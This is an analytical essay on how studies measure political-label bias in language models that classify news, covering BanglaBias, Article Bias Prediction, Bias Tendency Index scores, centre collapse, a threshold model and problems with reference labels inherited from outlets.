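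Specialists in data graphics are less keen on radar plots. Observable's *Avoid radar charts* argues that the lines between the spokes have no meaning, because nothing lies between one category and the next. Significance's *Off the radar here are some alternatives* adds that only the distance of each corner from the centre comes directly from the data, while the sides, angles and area also depend on how the designer arranged the categories. A radar plot with three spokes also loses the order of the political labels. "Neutral" belongs between "critical" and "government-leaning", but every corner of a triangle is next to both of the others.

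### Area and spoke order

The eye is drawn to the area of a polygon, especially a filled one. Shin, Shim and Oh (2024), in *Robust metabolic syndrome risk score based on triangular areal similarity*, built a medical risk score from three-spoke radar charts and give the formula for the area. For values x, y and z it comes to

area = (√3 / 4) × (xy + yz + zx)

Because the formula multiplies values together, area exaggerates differences. A model with an F1 of 0.8 on all three labels would cover four times the area of a model with 0.4 on all three.

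Shares behave differently because they must add up to 100%. The area of the triangle they form depends on how evenly the model spreads its answers and is largest when each label gets a third, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. If a model reversed the true shares, calling 47.5% of the articles government-leaning and 16.5% critical, its triangle would have exactly the same area as the black one. Qwen2.5-0.5B's triangle has no area because it collapses into a line along one spoke.

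Equal gaps can also look unequal. Moving one corner outwards adds area in proportion to the sum of the other two shares. On the black triangle, ten extra points on the government-leaning spoke would add about 1.6 times as much area as ten extra points on the critical spoke, if the other corners stayed where they were. In practice the other corners move inwards, but a surplus of the rare label still tends to look larger than an equal surplus of a common one.

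The area of a radar plot depends on the order of its spokes when there are more than three labels. With three, every order gives a rotation or mirror image of the same triangle. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* (Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 dietary oils and fats on four blood measurements, and the areas changed with the order of the measurements. J spokes can be arranged in (J − 1)! / 2 distinct orders, which is 3 for four labels, 12 for five and 360 for a seven-point political scale.

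If a model labels 40% of articles left, 40% right, 10% centre and 10% uncertain, its polygon on a radar plot covers 56% more area when the left and right spokes are adjacent than when they are opposite. Feldman, in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, warns that rearranging the spokes can even reverse a ranking based on area. Anyone who draws a radar plot of five or seven political labels should at least keep them in political order and ignore the area, although this order still puts the far left next to the far right.

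### What the radar plots leave out

A radar plot shows only the total share of each label, so its most important omission is how many articles a model labelled wrongly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 31% of the articles wrongly, but its errors cancel in the totals, as they did for the invented Model B. Its recovered shares are about 46% critical, 36% neutral and 18% government-leaning, against true shares of 47.5%, 36% and 16.5%. On a radar plot, its triangle would nearly cover the black one.

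The plots are also hard to read precisely. Lia and colleagues describe Llama-3.3-70B as close to the true distribution, with minimal deviations. But because it assigns too few neutral labels, the total variation distance between its label shares and the true ones is about 14 points, the largest in the massive group. The distance for Qwen3-235B-T, in the same group, is only about 2 points. Such a difference is easy to miss when seven triangles overlap on one plot.

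Radar plots usually have no uncertainty intervals. A designer could draw them as bars along each spoke, but with several models the bars would overlap near the centre, where there is least room. Without intervals, a five-point gap looks equally reliable whether it comes from 200 articles or 20,000.

A dot plot of the gaps q_k − p_k avoids several of these problems. Each model has a row with a dot for each label, and a vertical line at zero marks a perfect match. Dots to the right are surpluses and dots to the left are shortages. A horizontal bar through each dot can show its interval. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reviews chart-reading experiments which found that position along a shared axis was the most accurate way to present a number and area was one of the least accurate. Significance notes that charts with a straight axis can also show negative values, which are awkward to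 draw around a centre.

The table below gives recovered shares for eight models. The last column contains the values that a dot plot would show for the government-leaning label. The suffix "I" marks a model that answers directly, and "T" marks one that writes out its reasoning first.

| Model | Accuracy | Critical | Neutral | Government-leaning | Gap for government-leaning, in points (95% interval) |
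|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | – | 47.5% | 36% | 16.5% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +84 (78 to 89) |
| Qwen3-4B-I | 52% | 56% | 5% | 39% | +23 (16 to 30) |
| Qwen3-4B-T | 57% | 26% | 57% | 17% | 0 (−6 to 6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64% | 46% | 27% | 27% | +11 (5 to 17) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 56% | 22% | 22% | +5 (0 to 10) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 65% | 32% | 52% | 16% | 0 (−6 to 5) |
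| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 46% | 36% | 18% | +1 (−4 to 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 38% | 40% | 22% | +6 (0 to 11) |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they ignore the grouping of articles by event. Neither a dot plot nor a radar plot shows individual errors, so the accuracy column belongs next to the dot plot. Gemini and GPT-5-Mini have almost the same gap for the government-leaning label, but GPT-5-Mini has a large surplus of neutral labels, offset by a shortage of critical ones.

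The two Qwen3-4B models differ more from each other than most models do from their competitors. The direct version called 5% of the articles neutral, and the reasoning version 57%. The reasoning version also used the neutral label more often in two larger Qwen3 pairs, with a rise from 11% to 45% at 30 billion parameters and from 32% to 38% at 235 billion. A reader who saw results for only one version might conclude that Qwen models in general use the label too rarely or too often. Three pairs from one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model's tendency to choose a label can depend heavily on whether it reasons before answering.

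### The models' reasons

Lia and colleagues also read the reasons that models gave for wrong labels, and they describe three kinds of error.

A model can mistake an article for neutral because it quotes both sides, even when the annotators judged that it favours one. Qwen3-32B chose the neutral label for an article about clashes between protesters and a pro-government student organisation, because the article reported accusations and denials without taking a side. The reference label was critical, since the annotators saw criticism in how the article framed the events.

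Bangla news often attaches a respectful term to a politician's name, as in "Respected Minister", even in plain factual reports. The researchers suspect that models give these terms too much weight and read them as signs of support. They also found that models labelled articles government-leaning when the articles praised initiatives that the annotators thought deserved praise.

Qwen3-4B-T classified a neutral article as critical because it gave too much weight to one side's quotations. The article detailed the accusations of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, then in opposition, but it also carried the government's response.

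Some of these errors shift labels towards neutral, some towards support and some towards criticism. The study does not count how often each occurs, so they cannot explain a surplus of any one label. The explanation about respectful terms is also only a hypothesis. One of its two examples is a neutral report of a lockdown that DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled government-leaning. The model's stated reason, which did not mention honorifics, was that the report showed the government responding actively and left out critical perspectives. A simple test would be to remove the honorifics from a set of articles and ask the models to label them again.

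The models' stated reasons are weak evidence of how they decided. Lia and colleagues describe a procedure in which a model reasons and then decides, but the prompt they print asks for the label first and the reason second. A model that follows this format writes its explanation after giving its label. Only models that reason before they start their answer could have followed the order described.

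The annotators may also have used information that the models lacked. When they settled disagreements, they reconsidered the news outlets' political affiliations, but the prompt contained only the article's text. "Neutral" may be a reasonable answer for a model to give if an article seems balanced until one knows who published it.

### Do models overuse the government-leaning label?

Lia and colleagues base this claim on recall, which is often higher than precision for government-leaning articles. Recall is indeed higher for 21 of the 28 models, equal for two and lower for five. One of the five is Qwen3-235B-I, which they cite as an example of the tendency even though its recall is 0.64 and its precision 0.66. Three of the 21 (GLM-4.5, Qwen3-235B-T and Grok 4 Fast) used the label about 34 times instead of 33, too small a difference to show a tendency.

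Random errors would also produce a surplus of a label this rare. Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, was 71% accurate. With random errors, a model that accurate would use the label for about 24% of the articles, and Claude used it for 22%. Ten of the 28 models used the label more often than random errors would explain. Nine are Qwen models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and the other is DeepSeek-V3.1, the only one from the massive or proprietary groups. Four of the ten exceeded the expected number by six articles or fewer, which could easily be chance.

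Real errors are not random. The proprietary models' matrix shows, for example, that they rarely mistook one side for the other. The matrix also allows a check that does not assume random errors. In a collection with equal numbers of each label, the proprietary models' error rates would lead them to call about 29% of the articles government-leaning, less than the true third, and about 41% neutral. Their surplus of government-leaning labels in BanglaBias therefore comes from the mix of articles. Critical and neutral articles are so common there that even low error rates on them produce many false government-leaning labels. The same calculation gives about 33% government-leaning for the compact models, so as a group they do not overuse the label either. It gives 44% for the two nano models other than Qwen2.5-0.5B, so those two do overuse it.

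Tests on single models are less clear. Claude used the government-leaning label wrongly about 21 times and missed 10 articles that should have had it. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.07, while the ordinary and mid-p versions give about 0.05. This borderline result would not be significant after correction for multiple testing. Qwen3-1.7B used the label wrongly about 57 times and missed 11 articles, and every version of the test gives p far below 0.001.

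The general claim that models favour the government-leaning label therefore doesn't hold up, although several of the smaller Qwen models do use that label far too often. Whatever the cause, anyone who used Claude to count the government-leaning articles in this collection would still have found about 44 when there were 33.

The small models' surplus of government-leaning labels is more likely to come from the prompt than from support for the Bangladeshi government. The prompt lists "Govt leaning" first among the three labels, and the study reports no results for any other order, so Qwen2.5-0.5B may have chosen the first option every time. The results also changed when Lia and colleagues gave four models a second prompt, which added three worked examples and an instruction to judge tone, stance and framing. Qwen3-1.7B's share of government-leaning labels fell from about 39% to 5%, turning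 a large surplus into a large shortage, while Llama-3.3-70B's share rose from 22% to about 28%.

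## Left, centre and right labels on English-language news

BanglaBias sorted articles by their stance toward a government. Most research on political labelling instead uses American news with the labels left, centre and right, and much of it draws on a single collection, Article Bias Prediction (ABP), which holds about 35,000 articles with labels based on AllSides ratings. Four of the studies below tested models on all or part of ABP. They used different models and prompts but many of the same articles, so a quirk of the collection could affect all four results.

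### GPT-3.5 and the Bias Tendency Index

In 2024, Lin and colleagues ran one of the first such tests. They used ABP and FlipBias, which contains 1,022 sets of three articles, one each from the left, the centre and the right. Because the articles in each set cover the same event, a difference between the labels cannot come from a difference in the events.

GPT-3.5 called 60.5% of the left-wing articles in FlipBias centrist. To read a political lean from errors like this, Lin and colleagues defined two versions of the Bias Tendency Index (BTI):

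BTI-1 = (left articles called centre / all left articles) − (right articles called centre / all right articles)

BTI-2 = (centre articles called right / all centre articles) − (centre articles called left / all centre articles)

They interpret a positive value of either index as a left-leaning viewpoint, because a left-leaning model would rate left-wing articles as centrist and centrist articles as slightly right-wing.

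On FlipBias, GPT-3.5 had a BTI-1 of 0.06 and a BTI-2 of 0.01. It therefore called roughly 54% of the right-wing articles centrist, compared with 60.5% of the left-wing ones. With 1,022 articles on each side, the 95% interval for BTI-1 runs from about 0.02 to 0.10. The difference is probably real, but it is small compared with the share of articles on both sides that the model wrongly called centrist.

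Lin and colleagues also tested four other models. Their precision and recall scores treat left and right as one category, "biased", so readers can calculate how often each model labelled an article left or right. GPT-3.5, for example, gave one of these labels to 15.4% of the 2,044 left and right articles, or about 315. Its precision was 89%, so it must also have given one to about 39 of the 1,022 centre articles.

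| Model | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Left and right articles called left or right | Centre articles called left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.04 | +0.25 | 47% | 35% |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.01 | +0.07 | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | −0.57 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.06 | +0.01 | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | +0.06 | −0.04 | 30% | 11% |

The last two columns show that GPT-3.5 gave a wrong label to so few centre articles that its BTI-2 had to fall between -0.04 and 0.04. A value of 0.01 is therefore almost no evidence of balance. Vicuna labelled centre articles as left or right about as often as it did articles that were left or right, so its scores are little evidence of its politics or anything else.

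Mistral's BTI-2 of −0.57 is the largest value in the table, and Lin and colleagues describe the model as right-leaning. It labelled about 65% of centre articles left and 8% right. Mistral may judge centrist news to be left-wing, or it may simply answer "left" too often, perhaps because that was the first option in the prompt. A model that always answered "left" would have a BTI-2 of −1, the most right-leaning score possible. Lin and colleagues produced such a model by training GPT-3.5 further on left-wing articles alone. Mistral and Llama-2 also refused to answer or gave irrelevant responses in about 20% of the tests.

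Another problem is that BTI-1 ignores "uncertain" answers. GPT-3.5 gave neither a left nor a right label to about 85% of the left and right articles, but it called only about 57% centrist, so roughly 27% must have been "uncertain". If a model answered "uncertain" more often for right-wing articles and "center" more often for left-wing ones, its BTI-1 would be positive even if it recognised both kinds of slant equally well. This cannot fully explain GPT-3.5's result, because the model also identified right-wing articles correctly more often than left-wing ones.

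The overall figure hides large differences between topics. Lin and colleagues grouped the FlipBias articles into 152 overlapping topics, with about 82 articles each, so the average article counts towards four of them. Among the more frequent topics, BTI-1 ranged from +0.44 to −0.58:

| Topic | BTI-1 |
|---|---|
| Use of quotes and citations in journalism | +0.44 |
| President Obama's policies and actions | +0.31 |
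| Terrorist attacks and security measures | +0.31 |
| The Trump administration's response to Russia sanctions | −0.27 |
| Satirical commentary on political events | −0.30 |
| Media coverage of the Trump administration | −0.58 |

Some of this spread is noise. If a topic has about 27 left-wing and 27 right-wing articles, chance alone moves its BTI-1 by up to 0.26 either way in 95% of cases, and the most extreme of several dozen topics will often move further. Chance could therefore explain the +0.44, but −0.58 is too extreme. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may lean right on subjects connected with Trump. Another possible explanation is that left-wing articles about the coverage of Trump were openly hostile and so easy to recognise. The topic with the highest score is hardly political. An article full of quotations looks like straight reporting, whichever outlet published it, and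 BanglaBias also found models mistaking such articles for straight reporting.

### Centre collapse in newer models

GPT-3.5's strongest tendency was to label most left-wing and right-wing articles centrist, which researchers call centre collapse. In January 2026, Kennedy and colleagues tested nine newer models for it, using 12,000 ABP articles split equally between left, centre and right. They gave each model the headline, the text and a few worked examples, and required it to choose one of the three labels.

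| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 0.06 |
| Phi 4 mini | 35% | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34% | 0.00 |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the last two models were barely better than chance. All the commercial models used "center" far too often, although Claude and GPT-5 labelled articles left or right more often than the others did. Ministral, Phi and Qwen also overused "center", but to a lesser degree. Llama 3.1's labels instead tended to be further right than the reference labels.

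The commercial models other than DeepSeek also largely agreed with each other, even though they matched the reference labels so poorly. They may share a tendency, such as avoiding taking sides, or they may respond consistently to something in the text that the reference labels don't capture.

Models can score higher than this. *The explanation makes sense*, from February 2026, reports 62% accuracy for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the whole ABP collection. The whole collection has slightly more centre articles than a balanced sample, which helps a model that tends to answer "centre", but probably by only two or three percentage points. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the prompts and other parts of the two set-ups, since GPT-4o is unlikely to be much better at reading news than GPT-5.

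The prompts had an effect in the February study. The study also reports the mean absolute error, which counts 1 for confusing the centre with either side and 2 for confusing left with right. Subtracting the ordinary error rate from this gives the share of articles that the model labelled left when they were right, or right when they were left.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Placed on the opposite side |
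|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short definitions of the labels | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, short definitions of the labels | 62% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, long list of signs of left and right bias | 59% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, short definitions and lists of outlets by leaning | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, explanation followed by self-criticism | 51% | 11% |

With short definitions, GPT-4o mislabelled 38% of the articles, but nine out of ten of those errors involved the centre. Asking it to explain its label and then criticise its own answer nearly tripled the errors between left and right. In a separate test on news snippets averaging 77 words, GPT-4o placed about 3% on the opposite side when it gave only a label, 6% when it added a one-sentence explanation and 8% when it gave three bullet points. Explaining seems to make the model choose a side more often without making it more accurate. Of 60 articles selected for a later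 experiment with human readers, eight also received different labels depending on whether GPT-4o had to write a brief or a detailed explanation.

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that centre collapse may come from safety training, which teaches models to be cautious about controversial subjects. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and people make the same error without any safety training. Two trained annotators labelled those 60 articles for *The explanation makes sense*, and both chose "center" more often than it appears in the reference labels. They rarely confused left with right, and they agreed with each other on 91.7% of the articles. The study concludes that the annotators differed from the reference labels mainly over how much slant an article can have and still count as centrist.

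The instructions can also raise the threshold for labelling an article left or right. The prompts in the February study define left and right as "strong alignment" with a political agenda. A model following this definition should call a mildly left-wing article centrist, but it will be marked wrong if the publisher is rated left. Lin and colleagues' prompt did much the same by defining "center" as no obvious leaning.

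Another possibility is that the centre is hard to recognise. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) trained a smaller language model, DeBERTa-v3, to classify news by ideology. The model reached an F1 of 0.62 with three labels and 0.74 with only left and right, so the study dropped the centre. But guessing also scores higher with two labels, at about 0.50 instead of 0.33. After a correction for chance like the one in kappa, the model's two scores are close, at about 0.43 and 0.48. The centre may be somewhat harder to recognise than the sides, but this result doesn't suggest that difficulty alone could produce a collapse as large as GPT-3.5's.

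### Error directions that depend on the topic

Not every model favours the centre label. In *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) gave four models ABP articles on five topics: elections (4,232 articles), immigration (1,136), race and racism (421), LGBT issues (282) and abortion (251). The paper is another version of the study whose significance tests appear above.

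Gemini-2.5-flash was the most likely to call articles from both sides centrist, especially on race and LGBT issues. It missed more left-wing articles than any other model and fewer right-wing ones. GPT-4o-mini was better at recognising left-wing articles than right-wing ones. When Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 made mistakes, they tended to choose the opposite side instead of the centre. DeepSeek's result differs from what Kennedy and colleagues found for DeepSeek V3.2, a later version tested with a different prompt.

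All four models recognised left-wing articles best when the subject was immigration, but that was also one of the topics on which they most often mislabelled right-wing articles as left-wing. They may simply have been more likely to label articles about immigration "left".

Zhang and colleagues use an index to compare leftward and rightward errors. The index is +0.48 for GPT-4o-mini on elections and −0.61 for Gemini on race, and for some models its sign changes from topic to topic. These values are hard to trust because the printed definition counts right articles labelled centre as leftward errors but omits left articles labelled centre, and the methods section doesn't restate it. The researchers also removed all centre articles beforehand, so under that definition a rightward error can only be a left article labelled right.

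Gemini often called articles from both sides centrist, and under the printed definition those answers could only make it look more left-leaning. Yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini is closer to the right, so the omission may be a mistake in the write-up and not in the calculation. Until someone recomputes the index from the full confusion matrices, the pattern of recognised and missed articles is safer evidence than the index's signs.

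Removing the centre articles also meant that "center" was always a wrong answer, although the models could still give it. The results therefore cannot show whether a model that called many left-wing articles centrist had a sensible idea of the centre or called almost everything centrist.

### One error, two opposite readings

Two studies interpret the same kind of error in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 called more left-wing than right-wing articles centrist, and concluded that it leans left. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini missed more left-wing than right-wing articles, often by calling them centrist, and concluded that it is closer to the right.

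Each conclusion has a plausible explanation. People often fail to notice the slant of opinions they share, which supports Lin and colleagues' reading. Kennedy and colleagues reason the same way when they say that Llama 3.1, whose labels are too far to the right, has a "left-wing bias". But people also know their own side's vocabulary best, and a model trained mostly on right-wing text might likewise recognise right-wing cues easily and miss left-wing ones. This is closer to Zhang and colleagues' reasoning.

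Zhang and colleagues don't apply their rule consistently. They take Gemini's trouble with left-wing articles as a sign that it is aligned with the right, but on immigration they take the models' trouble with right-wing articles as a sign of "an overall conservative view on the topic". Under the rule they used for Gemini, that trouble would indicate a progressive view.

A rule that can support either political conclusion from the same errors doesn't measure politics. One of the two readings might still be defensible if each predicted a different pattern in the rest of the confusion matrix. A simple model of how labels arise can test this.

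### A threshold model

In a hypothetical model, every article has a position on a line, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right. Left articles average −1, centre articles 0 and right articles +1. The labeller estimates each position with random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It answers "left" if the estimate is below a lower cut-point a, "right" if it is above an upper cut-point b, and "centre" otherwise.

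The labeller may also have a shifted perception, so that every article looks further to the right than it is by an amount δ. For articles with average position μ, the probabilities are

P(left) = Φ(a − μ − δ)

P(right) = 1 − Φ(b − μ − δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. "Centre" gets whatever remains.

Widely spaced cut-points are enough to cause centre collapse. With no shift and cut-points at −1 and +1, the labeller calls 48% of left articles centrist, and its accuracy on balanced data is 56%. Moving the cut-points to −2 and +2, without changing how the labeller perceives the articles, raises the share of left articles called centrist to 84% and lowers accuracy to 42%, about the same as Grok 4's. A low score like those in Kennedy and colleagues' table could therefore come from a labeller that orders the articles quite well but uses the left and right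 labels too sparingly.

Now suppose that the labeller sees everything half a unit too far to the right (δ = 0.5), as Lin and colleagues' left-leaning model would, and puts its cut-points at −1 and +1. The result is this confusion matrix:

| Reference label | Called left | Called centre | Called right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Centre | 7% | 62% | 31% |
| Right | 1% | 30% | 69% |

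BTI-1 is +0.32 and BTI-2 is +0.24, so both indices report a clear left-wing lean.

A second labeller has the same noise but no shift. It puts its cut-points at −1.5 and +0.5, so it needs stronger evidence to call an article left than to call it right. Its confusion matrix is identical to the one above because the shift δ appears in the formulas only as a − δ and b − δ. Moving every article's perceived position to the right therefore has the same effect as moving both cut-points to the left by the same amount. A larger sample makes the matrix more precise but cannot show which explanation is correct.

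The second labeller's cut-points may not come from a political preference. Its instructions may describe left-wing bias more narrowly than right-wing bias, or its worked examples may include an unusually extreme left-wing article. It may also have learned from text in which people apply "right-wing" to milder positions than "left-wing", and a model could copy that usage without favouring anyone's policies.

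Zhang and colleagues' explanation differs slightly, because a model that misses left-wing cues would misjudge only the left-wing articles. Suppose that these appear at −0.5 instead of −1, that centre and right articles appear in the correct positions, and that the cut-points are at −1 and +1.

| Reference label | Called left | Called centre | Called right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 31% | 62% | 7% |
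| Centre | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Right | 2% | 48% | 50% |

The row for left articles is unchanged, so the rate at which a model calls left articles centrist cannot distinguish the two readings. BTI-1 is still positive, at +0.15. In the row for centre articles, however, the errors are now balanced and BTI-2 is zero. Zhang and colleagues might have used this row to support their reading, but they removed the centre articles from their study.

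Even a BTI-2 of zero would not prove that the model fails to recognise left-wing cues. The same matrix would result if the left-wing articles in the collection were written in a milder style than the right-wing ones and the model perceived this correctly. It would also result if agreeing with left-wing articles made the model see them as more moderate than they are but did not affect how it saw the others. Lin and colleagues' explanation based on agreement and Zhang and colleagues' explanation based on missed cues would then predict the same matrix.

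The confusion matrix can still rule out some explanations. If left and right articles are mirror images of each other, a uniform shift in perception always gives BTI-1 and BTI-2 the same sign. In 2024, GPT-4's BTI-1 was +0.06, but its BTI-2 was −0.04, because it labelled about 7% of centre articles left and only 3% right. Both values are unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. A uniform shift towards rating news as further right than it is would not produce these errors, unless the left and right articles differ in how strongly they are slanted. GPT-3.5's two positive values are compatible with a shift, but its BTI-2 was bound to be close to zero.

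The size of either index also depends on the width of the centre band. With the same half-unit shift but cut-points at −2 and +2, BTI-1 falls from 0.32 to 0.24 and BTI-2 from 0.24 to 0.06. A model with a wider centre band can therefore look less politically biased than one that places the articles at the same points on the scale. Ranking models by BTI, or treating a fall in BTI as proof that a model has become less partisan, confuses the width of the centre band with political lean.

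### Scores, definitions and more recent models

Researchers can avoid cut-points by asking the model for a number instead of a label. Dutta and colleagues did this for television news, and their main findings held with all five models even though the scores differed in scale and spread. A model that rates everything five points too liberal still puts the stations in the same order and the same distance apart. If the researchers had divided the scores into left, centre and right at fixed points, the five models could have given quite different shares of centrist news.

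A model that scores everything five points too liberal produces the same scores as one that sets the scale's midpoint five points off. Numerical scores therefore support comparisons between stations much better than claims about which model is neutral.

Another approach is to keep the articles fixed and change the definition of bias. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and two small open models rate 300 articles on a scale from 1 to 6 under each of 24 definitions, and gave the same task to 354 American participants. This directly tests how much a model's threshold for calling an article biased depends on the wording of the definition. The scale measures how biased an article is, not the direction of the bias, so the ratings can test whether a model is reluctant to call anything biased but cannot be used to calculate a BTI.

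Published left, centre and right tests do not yet cover the models of late 2026. The newest models in Kennedy and colleagues' comparison date from 2025, and the most recent model in any of these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6. An accuracy of 48% may not be the best current models can do, particularly since an older model reached 62% on the same collection with a different prompt. It is also unknown whether centre collapse has persisted. A stronger model might detect slant better and still call most articles centrist, because detecting slant is a separate step from deciding how much of it justifies a left or right label.

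## Who decides the correct label

A model that sorts articles has to apply some threshold for how much slant makes an article "left" or "right". The people who made the reference labels also had to choose a threshold, and a label tendency measures only the difference between the model's labels and theirs. A model without any political lean can look biased if those people used a different threshold or had information that the model lacked.

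### Labels inherited from the outlet

Rating a newspaper once takes much less work than reading everything it prints, so many researchers give each article the rating of its outlet. Computer scientists call this shortcut distant supervision. *Introducing MBIB* (2023), which brings together datasets on media bias, counted 20 datasets that use it.

An outlet's rating is an average, so individual articles may belong in a different category. For one kind of review, AllSides has six people from the left, centre and right judge 15 headlines and 7 full articles from an outlet's homepage. Its scale runs from −6 to +6, and it calls everything between −0.99 and +0.99 "Center". Suppose an outlet averages −1.2, just inside "Lean Left", and its articles' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the reviewers scored every article separately, about 40% would be rated Center. With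 the same spread, an outlet averaging −4 would have almost no Center articles.

The rating also covers things that no single article contains. AllSides' reviewers consider which stories an outlet chooses, and Ad Fontes Media often samples several sites on the same day so its analysts can notice omissions. This makes sense for rating an outlet, but a model given one article has no information about what the outlet left out.

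Labels inherited from outlets can make a model look biased even when it judges every article correctly. Suppose a collection has 100 articles each from left, centre and right outlets, and 40 of the left outlets' articles and 25 of the right outlets' are neutral reports. A model that judges every article correctly will call 55% of the collection centrist, although only 33% carry that label. Measured against the outlet labels, its accuracy will be 78% and its BTI-1 will be +0.15, which Lin and colleagues would read as a left-leaning viewpoint.

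This matters for Article Bias Prediction, the collection behind most of the English-language tests described above. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, built it from 34,737 articles from 73 outlets on the AllSides website. Only 1,080 of the labels (3.1%) differ from the outlet's rating, although they criticise distant supervision and present their own labels as manual judgements of individual articles.

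Baly and colleagues conclude that an article usually shares its outlet's leaning, but it is more likely that most of the articles inherited their outlets' labels. The procedures the paper cites, such as blind surveys and community feedback, are AllSides' methods for rating outlets. People who read the articles one by one also disagree with the labels more often, as the two annotators for *The explanation makes sense* did. If the labels are inherited, the 97% match between article and outlet labels can't show whether inheriting them is safe.

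The paper describes some evidence that it isn't. In a 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news, teams could train their systems on 754,000 articles with inherited labels and on a much smaller set labelled by hand. All the best systems did better when they ignored the 754,000. Baly and colleagues also found that a classifier can learn to recognise an outlet's style instead of its politics, and then fail on outlets it has never seen.

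The word "center" is also defined inconsistently. Baly and colleagues state that it means a centrist ideology, not an absence of bias, whereas Lin and colleagues' prompt defined it as no obvious leaning. A neutrally written report from a left-wing paper is therefore "left" in the reference labels but "center" under the prompt's definition, so some of the centre collapse in these tests probably comes from the labels. How much depends on how many such reports partisan outlets publish, which the labels don't record.

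### Where "neutral" ends

Asking people to read each article avoids inherited labels, but the readers still have to agree on what counts as neutral. The two annotators of BanglaBias agreed on 73.5% of the 200 articles, and most of their disagreements were about whether an article was neutral or critical. The remaining 53 articles went to a third annotator, who also considered the outlets' political affiliations.

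The outlet's reputation, which the models never saw, therefore still influenced the labels where the text was most ambiguous. *In Plain Sight* (2019), by contrast, used 300 articles in sets of three on the same story. Its annotators did not know which outlet had published each article, and they settled disagreements by comparing the articles in a set.

Disputed labels don't account for all of the models' errors. If the third annotator always sided with one of the first two, those two would match the final labels on about 87% of the articles on average, compared with 74% for the best model.

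Lia and colleagues call neutrality in Bangladesh's polarised media "a negotiated discursive position rather than a natural default". In an invented example of how this affects measurement, two careful annotators and a model label 100 articles. Half of the articles in each slanted group lean left and half lean right, and none of the three ever labels a left-leaning article as right-leaning or the reverse.

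| Articles | Number | Annotator A | Annotator B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 30 | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| One-sided quotations only | 20 | slanted | neutral | neutral |
| A few loaded words only | 20 | slanted | neutral | slanted |
| Openly partisan | 30 | slanted | slanted | slanted |
| Total called neutral | | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The model overuses "neutral" by 20 points if annotator A's labels are treated as correct, and underuses it by 20 points if annotator B's are. In both cases its accuracy is 80% and McNemar's test gives p < 0.001, so neither high accuracy nor a significant result reveals a problem with the claim that the model overuses or underuses the label, and a larger sample wouldn't either.

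Annotators can also treat the two sides differently. Suppose that annotator C labels all the mildly left-wing articles neutral and all the mildly right-wing ones right-wing, as someone with left-wing views might. C's labels are 15 left, 50 neutral and 35 right, while the model's are 25, 50 and 25. The model is again 80% accurate, but BTI-1 is −0.29 and BTI-2 is −0.20. Lin and colleagues would interpret both values as signs of a right-leaning model, although only the annotator leans in this example.

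### Which people does a model agree with?

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-oss-120b to rate the credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets from their names. They compared the answers with surveys of different political camps and with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American website that they treat as the expert. The table gives rank correlations for the American outlets, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

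| Ratings | With experts | With Democrats | With Independents | With Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias, models | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Political bias, experts | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Credibility, models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Credibility, experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed more with Democrats than with Republicans, but so did the experts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the apparent left-wing lean may come from the models' closeness to expert opinion. The table fits this, since a model that copied MBFC exactly would also agree more with Democrats, but the table doesn't show whether MBFC is neutral. The models may have copied MBFC to some extent, because GPT-oss and Llama occasionally named MBFC or AllSides in their explanations.

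The study also marks Llama's correlation of −0.24 with Republicans as significant, but with only 27 outlets, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Rank correlations don't detect a constant shift, so a model that placed every outlet one step too far left would still score 1.

Political camp mattered much less in Germany, at least for ratings of bias. The models' correlations with seven camps, including people who reject mainstream media, were all between 0.89 and 0.97.

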